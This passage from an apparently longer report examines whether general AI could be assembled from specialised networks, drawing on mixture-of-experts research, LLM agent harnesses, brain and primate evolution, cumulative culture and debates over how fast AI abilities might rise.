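The router is hard to train. Salatiello distinguishes hard routing, where a module either runs or doesn't, from soft routing, where all modules run to some degree. Hard routing saves computation, but ordinary training methods don't work on it directly, because a module that didn't run gives no information about whether it would have done better. Soft routing is easy to train but saves no computation. Mixture-of-experts models compromise by running only the few experts with the highest weights.

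Mixture-of-experts models resemble the brain mostly in name. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) says they mirror the way specialised brain regions work together, but when developers at the French company Mistral AI examined their own such model, Mixtral, in 2024, they found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics. Biology and philosophy papers went to much the same experts. The patterns they did find had more to do with the form of the text, such as the indentation of computer code.

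The router in a mixture-of-experts model works on one piece of a word at a time, so it never handles a whole task such as comforting a friend. The loss rewards good predictions however the experts divide the work. Developers also adjust the training so that all experts get a similar amount of work, because an idle expert wastes expensive hardware, and an expert in gossip would be idle most of the time. A division of labour like the one Han and colleagues found can form without design, but it need not match the subtasks that engineers defined.

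Larger models may route words to experts more by meaning. In 2025 Matthew Olson and colleagues compared the experts that DeepSeek-R1 used for the same word in different senses, and concluded that its routing depended more on meaning than that of earlier models. Separating word senses, such as a river bank and a savings bank, is still a much narrower specialisation than having a module for social reasoning.

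In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave the experts brain-like functions. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, comes largely from the team that applied the language localiser to LLMs. They took small pretrained LLMs and made four copies of every layer, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. These were modelled respectively on the brain's language, multiple-demand, theory-of-mind and default mode networks. The default mode network is active when people rest, remember or imagine. They then trained the model in three stages.

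1. An LLM wrote step-by-step answers to 3,000 questions, and another LLM labelled each sentence with the expert it suited. Each expert learned from its own sentences.
2. With the experts frozen, the router learned from the same data which expert to use.
3. The whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary examples without any labels.

The division survived the third stage, even though that stage took up most of the training. Removing the logic expert caused large losses on two maths tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Removing the language expert lowered performance on everything. AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied localisers from neuroscience. The multiple-demand localiser identified the logic expert, as they had hoped, but the language localiser identified the language expert only in the early layers and the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind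 localiser worked worst, perhaps because it has only ten pairs of texts.

The fair comparison is with a model that has the same four copies and training data but no assigned jobs. The brain-like model did as well or better on reasoning tests, though for the larger of the two main models the difference was significant only on some tests. The brain-like model did best when the researchers removed the expert that was least useful for a given test. They used the test results to choose which expert to remove, and such results would not be available for an unfamiliar task.

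A brain-like division seems to have little downside, and it makes a model easier to understand and steer because a user can switch an expert off. But it is weak evidence for step 3, because all four experts began as copies of one pretrained model and so shared its knowledge and its way of representing information. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know what happens when someone adds a fifth expert to a finished model.

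### One common format instead of many translators

Experts copied from one model can use each other's output from the start, but networks with different origins cannot. CALM solved this for two models by training a connection between them. Linking every pair this way takes many more connections as the number of models grows. Ten modules that each communicate directly with all the others need 10 × 9 = 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair. If each module instead has one translator into a common format and one out of it, ten modules need only 20, and an eleventh adds 2 instead of 20.

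Global workspace theory offers a design for joining separate networks. In 2024 Benjamin Devillers, Léopold Maytié and Rufin VanRullen built a small version for pictures and text. They trained a separate network for each, froze both, and then trained translators into and out of a shared workspace. In part of the training, which needed no captions, the system translated a picture's representation into text form and back, and was penalised for any difference from the original. The system needed four to seven times fewer matched pairs of picture and text than a version trained only on matched pairs.

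That is a useful saving, but there were only two kinds of input, and the pictures were simple computer-generated scenes. Nobody has shown that a workspace lets a dozen separately built networks solve problems together. The strongest evidence of something like a workspace in a capable system is the J-space in Claude, but Claude's parts were all trained together, so no engineer had to design the common format.

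### An LLM that calls tools and other agents

Most composite systems in 2026 use ordinary text as the common format. The standard design consists of an LLM and a harness, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, reduce to an equation:

agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

An agent here is a system that acts, observes the effect and uses it to adapt what it does next. The harness makes this possible by running a loop. It gives the LLM a prompt that contains the task, any saved notes and a description of the available tools. The LLM writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a sum for a calculator or a query for a search engine. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the LLM again.

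An LLM that can't read images could still split a restaurant bill from a photograph. It could use an image network to extract the text, send the prices to a calculator, and then write a message telling each guest what they owe. The LLM performs the roles of both r and g, since it chooses the tools and combines their results. Connecting a new tool often takes no further training, because the LLM can follow a written description of it. This makes the LLM far more flexible than CALM, which needed training examples for each combination.

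But the flexibility comes from the LLM. The system would be useless without it, whereas losing the calculator would only make it bad at long sums. A successful agent is therefore evidence that specialised help makes a fairly general network more useful, but much weaker evidence that joining specialised networks makes them general. The design is closer to Duncan's picture of the brain, in which one network handles almost any hard problem and draws on many others, than to a group of equally important networks.

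*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues that a single LLM should not have this central role, because the human brain has several kinds of cognition with different mechanisms while an LLM has one mechanism for everything. On this view, teaching an LLM to process images or sound adds new kinds of input but not new kinds of thinking. The paper proposes separate modules, including one that organises learned facts and concepts, so that developers could retrain or upgrade each module without rebuilding the whole system. This is a good argument for adding a proper memory to an agent, but the premise that an LLM has only one mechanism looks doubtful because Han and colleagues have found different neurons behind different kinds of reasoning.

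A harness can also connect several LLMs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team in which one Claude model directed several smaller ones did about 90 per cent better than a single Claude agent on the company's own test of research tasks. The team used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a related test, Anthropic found that the amount of text processed explained most of the differences in performance, so much of the gain may come from doing more work in parallel.

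Teams of agents may do worse than a single agent when a task can't be split up. Yubin Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations. A team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on a financial task whose parts could be done in parallel. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse, since errors multiply along a chain and agents that talk to each other have less capacity left for the problem. Stronger single agents also gained less from teammates. This casts some doubt on the idea that intelligence comes from the number of cooperating parts, because long chains of dependent steps are common in difficult work.

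### Can a whole be general when no part is?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic answer in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes the mind as a large society of simple processes, none of them intelligent. A child who builds a tower of blocks uses one process to find a block, another to grasp it, a third to put it on top, and a fourth that only switches the others on in the right order. Minsky argued that intelligence comes from the great variety of these parts, not from any single trick. Today's LLM agents do not test his idea, because the LLM at the centre is much more capable than any of his simple processes.

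Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI could perform every kind of task through many separate services, such as translating, designing circuits or diagnosing disease, without any single agent that does everything. AI can increasingly develop new services too. This answers the forum sceptic who complained that someone would always have to write the conversation module by hand, since Drexler would have another service write it. General ability then belongs to the whole system of development. The weak point is the service that writes the others, because a service that can produce a competent service for any new task must understand a great deal about all of them, and it starts to look like the general system that the proposal was meant to avoid.

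In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general ability may first appear in a group of cooperating LLM agents, each below the level of AGI but with different skills and tools. A request for a market analysis, for example, might pass from an agent that plans to one that searches, one that reads financial tables and one that writes code. They argue that developers who test only individual models could therefore miss the arrival of AGI. Such a group would differ from a company. The employees of an aircraft manufacturer can together build an airliner that none of them could build alone, but each employee already has general intelligence and uses it to deal with cases that the company's procedures don't cover.

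A patchwork of agents could form quickly, because a common standard for finding and hiring one another might connect thousands of them within months. But if most additions contribute only a little, as is likely in a large collection, the system's ability would rise smoothly except for jumps from a few unusually important tools.

Salatiello, who calls modularity the bedrock of intelligence, bases his argument partly on engineering. Designers can improve, add or reuse parts of a modular system without redesigning the rest. He also cites computer simulations of evolution in which networks became modular when their goals kept changing but shared the same subgoals. These networks adapted faster to new goals, which is good evidence that modular systems learn efficiently in a changing world. However, their modules evolved together, so they had plenty of time to adapt to one another.

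Kurshan (2023), in *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, also wants to build AGI from many subsystems, but is more cautious about using existing ones. She criticises developers for extending narrow systems in the hope of completing a list of abilities, with almost no design of the whole. She concedes that combining separate capabilities is still an open problem and may require complete redesigns. This is a serious problem for the argument from the brain, because step 2 counts existing networks as progress towards the parts of a general system.

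### The bitter lesson

The history of AI research is another reason to doubt that separate networks can be joined into a general system. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton argued that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which worked well at first but were then overtaken by simpler methods that could use more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. People who divide intelligence into modules may be making the same mistake, because the division reflects how people think minds work.

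DeepMind's Go programs show this happening. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had one network for suggesting moves and another for judging positions. A year later AlphaGo Zero did both with a single network. By DeepMind's estimate, merging the two was worth about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 600 means an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−600/400)) ≈ 0.97,

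or 97 points from 100 games. Merging was only one of several improvements, and AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version by 100 games to nil.

Until 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode used three networks in sequence. One turned speech into text, an LLM wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. OpenAI then replaced them with GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound. In the earlier system, the LLM never received the speaker's tone of voice or laughter, because the transcript left them out. Training each network to do its own job better would not have helped, since even a perfect transcript contains no tone of voice. When one network learns the whole task, training can adjust any weight that contributed to an error in the final reply, including the weights that process sound. The average delay before a reply also fell, from 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 to about a third of a second.

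Sutton's lesson applies most strongly to divisions that people design by hand. It applies less to a mixture-of-experts model, where the router learns the division and improves it with more computation. AlphaGo Zero also kept one untrained part, a program that searches through possible continuations of the game. Sutton approves of search because, like learning, it can use more computation. LLMs likewise still call calculators, because exact arithmetic takes little computation on ordinary hardware.

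If the lesson holds for agents, better LLMs should gradually take over what harnesses do for them now. This has partly happened, since developers no longer need to write out every step of a task, but the choice of harness can still greatly change a strong model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games. Single networks have outperformed systems of separate parts most often where there was plenty of training data for the whole task, and a general system must also handle tasks for which there is none.

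### Are the parts of a mind like organs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, objects to treating intelligence as a list of parts. He describes it as a system of many interdependent subsystems, some specialised for skills in the outside world and others for internal functions. He compares them to the heart, whose function is to supply the body with oxygen, not to catch prey. Removing it kills a person rather than making them slightly less capable.

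This is a problem for step 2, because the subtasks that networks already do, such as recognising faces or translating, are mostly skills. If a mind consists of organs, a collection of skills lacks the functions that make the skills work together, and improving the skills won't supply those functions. Yudkowsky gives the example of picturing a triangular light bulb. He imagined a glass pyramid, then noticed that its edges would be sharp and rounded them off, all in about a second. He had to turn a flat shape into a solid one and use knowledge about glass to change the picture while it was forming. A module for words that only passed its finished output to a module for pictures could not do this.

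Later work answers part of the objection. Google's Imagen (2022) generates pictures from descriptions by connecting an image network to a language network that was trained only on text and then kept frozen. So one part of such a system can be finished long before the other exists. But the image network was trained with the language network already attached, so it adapted to it, as Yudkowsky would expect.

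The heart comparison also fits some parts of the brain better than others. The men with aphasia who could no longer follow the grammar of a sentence could still subtract, so arithmetic does not depend on the language network as the body depends on the heart. Damage to the frontal lobes affects reasoning about many subjects, so the comparison fits them better. Perhaps a mind has a few parts that everything depends on and many that engineers could add, remove or replace. In that case, it matters a great deal which kind current systems lack.

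According to Yudkowsky, the parts need not all appear at once in finished form. He argued that evolution, which has no foresight, produced very complex subsystems for other purposes until they included everything needed for general intelligence. Human designers can plan ahead, so he expected a successful AI project to start with crude subsystems designed to work together. These would form a complete but feeble mind, which the project would then make more sophisticated.

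An LLM with a growing set of tools arguably follows that order, since it had some competence in almost every subject before it gained specialised tools, although its developers did not design its subsystems. If so, AI has reversed the sequence that Yudkowsky attributes to evolution, in which the specialised parts came first. Anyone who argues from biology to AI then has to explain why the change would be just as gradual in reverse.

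## Did human intelligence arise gradually?

Step 4 of the argument is that biological minds changed gradually. This is largely true of brains, but much less clearly true of human achievements. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago. Since then, humans have developed nuclear reactors, while chimpanzee technology has advanced only as far as using stones to crack nuts. People who expect AGI to arrive abruptly often cite this contrast.

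### How the brain grew

Three million years ago, our ancestors or their close relatives had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a large chimpanzee's. Ours average about 1,350. Du and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and Process in Hominin Brain Size Evolution Are Scale-Dependent*, found that a gradual increase fits the fossil skulls best. Most of the growth happened within lineages, and the rest came from larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones dying out.

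Three million years is 120,000 generations of 25 years, so an increase in brain volume of 900 cubic centimetres over that time averages 0.0075 cubic centimetres per generation. That is a fraction of a drop of water. There are too few fossils to show what happened over a few hundred generations, so the growth may still have come in bursts.

Brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. To count them, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue until only the cell nuclei remain, stains those from neurons, and counts a sample. Her laboratory found that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because the neurons are also larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as large. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

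Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, its ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is what you would expect of a primate, and other primates have higher ratios. The paper suggests that our ancestors may have escaped a limit on the energy available for more neurons. Herculano-Houzel's favoured explanation is cooking, which makes food easier to digest.

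The table gives counts by her laboratory and its collaborators. The chimpanzee figures are estimates from the primate rule.

| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex, or its counterpart in birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 385 g | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
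| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The total number of neurons can't be what makes humans clever, because elephants have more neurons than we do. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of special demands of sensing and movement. Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The human advantage*, therefore attributes our abilities to having more neurons in the cortex than any other species. However, in 2014 another group, using a different counting method, reported about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, which is more than humans have. If that figure is right, the number of cortical neurons alone doesn't explain human abilities either.

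The human figures are also less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion neurons and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In each study, individuals differed by 100 per cent or more. The main finding still holds, since even 61 billion is about twice the estimate for a chimpanzee.

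A brain could have ordinary proportions overall but still have enlarged areas that matter for reasoning, the obvious candidate being the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes. Gabi and colleagues found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons in human evolution (described in Neuroscience News, *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, 2016). Donahue and colleagues (2018) measured volume instead, and found that the prefrontal share of the cortex was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques, but only 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees.

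The connections between brain areas may have changed more than the number of neurons. A bundle of fibres that links language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. So the human brain is mostly a larger version of a primate brain, but it is probably also connected differently.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Brain anatomy can't show how far abilities differ. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward under a moving cup or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were about the social world, such as following somebody's gaze to find a reward or learning to open a tube by watching a person do it.

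The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right on the physical tests, and the orangutans got 59 per cent. On the social tests the children got 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, because the children would then have done better on both kinds of test. They proposed instead that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people.

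There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The experimenters were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to interpret the gestures of another species. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* also notes that in some studies children do better than apes on physical tasks.

The tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that baboons and macaques, given the full set, did about as well as the great apes on most of it. A chimpanzee has over four times as many neurons as a macaque. If a fourfold difference in neurons barely shows in the scores, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers doesn't establish that their general abilities are equal. The tie does at least show that a two-and-a-half-year-old's brain,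 already much larger than a chimpanzee's, gives no large advantage on simple physical problems.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a version of the tests adapted for birds. By four months of age, ravens also performed similarly to adult apes on tasks involving quantities, cause and effect, and social skills, though they had trouble with some others. A raven's brain weighs about a twenty-seventh as much as a chimpanzee's and has no six-layered cortex like ours. The raven's lineage separated from that of mammals more than 300 million years ago.

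The evidence from ravens gives the gradual argument some support, because it suggests that evolution found more than one route to flexible problem-solving and that a system need not copy the layout of the human brain to achieve it. But this evidence is about abilities that apes also have. Only one surviving lineage has whatever separates humans from apes, so we can't check whether there is more than one way to get it.

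### A difference in kind?

Charles Darwin held that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, was one of degree and not of kind. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed. They accepted that animals learn about objects, causes and companions, but argued that animals cannot reason about relations separately from the particular things related.

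In one of their examples, researchers trained pigeons to make one response to a display of 16 identical icons and another to a display of 16 different ones. The birds also succeeded with new icons, as they would if they understood "same". But they often treated a display of only a few different icons as "same", which a person who understands the word would not do.

Entropy, a measure of variety, accounts for the pattern. For n equally common kinds of icon it is

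entropy = log₂ n.

Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4, two different icons have an entropy of 1, and identical icons have an entropy of 0. A bird that responds to the amount of variety will therefore treat two different icons as more like the "same" displays it learned than the "different" ones. Penn and colleagues argue that many apparent successes at abstract reasoning in animals have explanations of this sort. Humans also compare one relation with another, as when we see that a nest is to a bird as a kennel is to a dog. Penn and colleagues found this gap between humans and other animals in nearly every area of thought they examined, and argue that language or culture alone could not explain it.

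Some later experiments narrow the gap. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons had learned, after many thousands of trials, to match a pair of identical shapes with another pair of identical shapes, and a pair of different shapes with another pair of different shapes. In 2015 two crows did this kind of matching without specific training. Entropy could still explain success with such pairs, but this explanation is less plausible when an animal handles new combinations of colour, shape and size.

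Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi make the strongest recent case that human and animal intelligence differ in degree, in *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity* (2024). They argue that evolution increased the human brain's overall capacity to process information and share it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. If they are right, theories that attribute human uniqueness to one special ability are mistaken about the cause, because a larger capacity helps with grammar, number and understanding other minds. They also hold that differences of degree in capacity can produce differences of kind in thought.

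A gradual improvement in working memory might produce a much larger improvement in analogy. To compare two relations, such as bird to nest and dog to kennel, an animal has to keep four things in mind. Suppose it keeps each in mind with probability q, independently of the others, so that it keeps all four with probability q⁴. That is 6 per cent when q is 0.5, 24 per cent when q is 0.7 and 66 per cent when q is 0.9. An animal with a low q would seem to lack analogy altogether, and an observer who compared it only with an animal with a high q would report a difference in kind, even though the two differed only in q.

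Cantlon and Piantadosi were also part of a team that tested the ability to put one structure inside another, a popular candidate for a uniquely human ability. Participants learned to touch brackets on a screen in nested order, so that the pair "( )" goes inside the pair "[ ]". Adults in the United States, adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia and children aged three to five all spontaneously applied the pattern to new brackets. Monkeys did so only after extra training. This suggests that humans and monkeys differ in degree rather than in kind, at least for this ability.

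The capacity theory fits the neuron counts better than Penn's does, because it predicts a scaled-up primate brain. But it is harder to test than it appears, because "capacity" can explain almost any result unless researchers measure it independently and predict in advance which tasks will suffer from having less of it. The difference between doing something at once and doing it after thousands of trials is also large, whatever we call it. The dispute matters for AI because Penn's view implies that a mind needs some mechanism for relations that more capacity wouldn't supply. On Cantlon and Piantadosi's view, scaling up could be enough, though particular abilities might develop quite rapidly as capacity grows.

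### Culture and the accuracy of copying

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and its brain was already about its present size early on. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, so neither was produced by a sudden enlargement of the brain shortly before. Earlier tools changed very slowly. People made one general type of stone hand axe for more than a million years, while their brains grew considerably.

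The usual explanation is culture. People inherit tools, words and institutions, modify them and pass them on, so each generation starts from the last one's results. No single person could have invented the aeroplane from nothing, for example. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose theory *The SocialAI school* summarises, calls this process cumulative cultural evolution.

Copying has to be accurate for this to work, and people copy unusually closely. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), a person got a reward out of a box using some actions that did nothing useful. When the box was transparent, so the pointless actions were visible as such, chimpanzees tended to skip them, while three- and four-year-old children copied them all. Skipping them is more efficient with a transparent box, but copying everything preserves procedures that nobody involved understands. Many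 useful procedures are like that, including traditional ways of removing poison from plants.

Small children are much worse at inventing than at copying. In 2011 Sarah Beck and colleagues asked children to use a pipe cleaner to get a small bucket out of a tube. Few children under six thought of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook, but nearly all did so once somebody showed them how. A captive crow named Betty had earlier solved a similar problem with wire, although biologists later found that wild crows of her species also bend twigs. The children's advantage over the crow was their ability to learn from a demonstration.

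A small biological change might have been enough to encourage such learning. In *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, Moore (2025) discusses Kliesch's proposal, made the same year, that slow motor development predisposes us to learn from others throughout life. Human infants are alert long before they can walk, so they spend months watching their carers, whereas young chimpanzees can go and explore for themselves. Moore finds the hypothesis elegant, but it has not been confirmed.

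The mathematics of copying shows how gradual changes in brains could produce an abrupt change in achievements. Suppose that each person who knows a skill tries to pass it to one other person, and that copying succeeds with probability p. The average number of people in the chain, including the inventor, is

1 / (1 − p).

This is 10 people when p = 0.90 and 20 when p = 0.95. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses these figures, which come from work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, to suggest that culture became much more useful quite abruptly as copying errors fell.

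Doubling the length of a chain doesn't amount to a threshold, however. A threshold also requires an assumption about where new skills come from. Suppose a hypothetical population has 100 skills, and each generation keeps a fraction p of the existing skills and adds new ones. It might add a fixed number, say five. Or it might add seven for every 100 it already has, because people make new skills by combining old ones, as a bow and arrow combines string, bent wood and a sharp point.

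| Chance of copying a skill | Skills after 100 generations, if people add 5 per generation | Skills after 100 generations, if people add 7 per 100 existing skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.93 | 71 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 724 |

With a fixed number of inventions, better copying helps steadily. When inventions build on each other, the population loses nearly everything if copying accuracy is below 0.93 and grows without limit if it is above. This is the chain reaction that Cannell describes. Brains could improve at copying by tiny steps for a hundred thousand years, and one of those steps would take the population past the critical value without any unusual change in an individual brain.

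Some skills are easier to copy than others, so a real population could pass the critical value for fishing long before it did so for boat-building, and the number of skills it could sustain might rise quite smoothly. Population size also matters, because a large group has more teachers and inventors. But the model shows how a society's abilities could change abruptly even though what one person could do without help from others probably changed gradually, so whether human intelligence arose gradually depends on which of the two is meant.

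### What follows for AI

The argument from chimpanzees to abrupt AGI has three premises.

1. Human abilities rose enormously while the brain changed little.
2. So intelligence itself has places where a small improvement in a mind brings a large gain in general ability.
3. AI development will reach such a place too.

Yudkowsky has argued most forcefully that human intelligence did not arise gradually. He holds that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our brain technology but far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. He reasons that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, some fairly small change must have produced them all. Byrnes and others who expect an undiscovered core of intelligence also cite how general human intelligence is.

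A human brain has only about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and AI developers can triple the compute for a training run with one large budget, which seems to make the argument more alarming. But the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 used nearly seven triplings more compute than GPT-3. If every tripling had the effect it had on apes, developers would already have crossed several gaps like the one between chimpanzees and humans. The argument therefore holds only if a particular tripling, or a change of design, has an unusually large effect.

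Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the use of human feedback to train LLMs, rejects the second premise. In a 2018 essay he argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproduction, not for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Individuals gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group generations later. When selection did favour these skills, they improved quickly because it had not been improving them before.

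A physicist who suddenly needs abstract algebra may learn it in a few months because she has spent years on other mathematics. Someone who tracked only her algebra would see a jump, but it would reflect what she had been studying rather than anything about algebra. Christiano thinks that AI differs because developers select for usefulness all the time, so usefulness should improve smoothly. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

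*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that his explanation does not explain away the jump itself. Evolution moves in small steps without foresight, so if it produced a rapid rise in ability, there must be steep places in the landscape of possible minds, and a process that looks for improvement directly should find them sooner. The point about steepness is fair, but a rise that took thousands of generations, each a tiny change, would also fit a long, moderately steep slope. The objection depends on a much steeper rise, and neither the skulls nor the neuron counts show one.

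Ngo accepts that Christiano's explanation is possible but doubts both assumptions it depends on. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture if evolution had been selecting for it. Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture and roughly estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

- Culture is not very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills (40 per cent).
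- It would be useful, but selection on individuals doesn't favour it (45 per cent). For example, language helps only if there is both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker.
- It is too complex for such animals to acquire (15 per cent).

Only the middle explanation clearly supports Christiano. The other two imply that some abilities become valuable or attainable only once others are in place, so an AI could improve rapidly at that point even if its developers had worked carefully towards it.

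The other assumption is that developers, unlike evolution, will not overlook something simple and powerful. Ngo points out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons* (1969). He also thinks that a late discovery might now have a larger effect, because new ideas increasingly multiply what compute can do. If ability were the product of compute and the quality of ideas, an idea that doubled quality from 1 to 2 would add 10 points when compute was 10, but 1,000 points when it was 1,000. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that general ability follows, in which case they would no longer be selecting for usefulness directly.

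Ngo gives a probability of 50 per cent to the first assumption and 30 per cent to the second. If they are independent, the chance that both hold is 15 per cent, which would make Christiano's reply weak. Yet Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he regards these arguments as speculative and as a small part of what matters. He may also set too strict a test. Christiano needs developers only to keep choosing the more useful of the systems they have, rather than to find every simple improvement, and companies with customers have strong reasons to choose this way. Ngo himself notes that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so a system with uneven abilities can still earn money, whereas an animal with similar gaps would die.

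Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the third premise. A "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Pope also qualifies the first premise, saying that individual brains' abilities improved smoothly with size and efficiency, and that the explosion came when culture removed a bottleneck.

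Death limited how much learning could accumulate, because an animal lost everything it had learned when it died, except what a few changed genes carried forward. Pope estimates that a brain makes about two learning updates a second, or roughly 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one in the same time. If culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Humans were the first to use this enormous untapped supply of lifetime learning.

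Pope argues that AI developers have no such unused resource. They already put most of their compute into training one large model instead of spreading it over millions of small ones that they then delete. They start each new model from scratch, but this wastes little compute because each model uses so much more than the last. If every model used ten times the compute of its predecessor, reusing all the earlier training would add about 11 per cent to the newest model's compute (a tenth, plus a hundredth, plus a thousandth and so on).

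Others add that LLMs did not need to build up a culture first. Early humans needed better copying to build up knowledge, but better copying was useful only once there was knowledge worth copying. An LLM can be trained from the start on much of what people have written down.

Pope's reasoning depends on a view of the biology that Penn and colleagues would reject. If individual human brains contain a mechanism for reasoning about relations that apes lack, culture doesn't account for all of human intelligence, and Pope can't fully explain it by the removal of a bottleneck. His argument is stronger if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, or if the toddlers Herrmann studied really do resemble chimpanzees except in learning from others.

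AI may also have a bottleneck that he does not count. Because an LLM's weights stay fixed, most of what it learns during a task is lost when the task ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Copies of a popular model do an enormous number of tasks a day, so if developers found a reliable way to accumulate what the copies learn, the gain could be large and quick. It would probably be much smaller than the gain humans got from culture, because developers already keep some of this learning by saving notes and training new models on records of older models' work.

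Pope allows that progress could become very fast, either because AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do or because they gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments faster than human scientists can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly introduce a way of learning many thousands of times faster than any before it, and because developers can experiment with early versions of each.

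## Do abilities appear suddenly as networks grow?

Researchers cannot rerun human evolution with brains of different sizes, but they can train a series of AI models that differ mainly in size and give them all the same tests. If ability rises smoothly with training compute, scores should climb steadily from one model to the next, but in the early 2020s, scores on many tests did not rise steadily.

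### The jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. Their graphs plot test scores against training compute, with equal spacing for each tenfold increase in compute. For an emergent ability, scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach some size, and then rise.

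One test asked models to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they were trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. Another test, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Some techniques also worked only in large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help below about 10²³ FLOP.

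Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) report in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

Test scores that stay flat as models grow do not prove that the models' design lacks something. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on one version of it. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which also reads in one direction, with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and PaLM beat chance.

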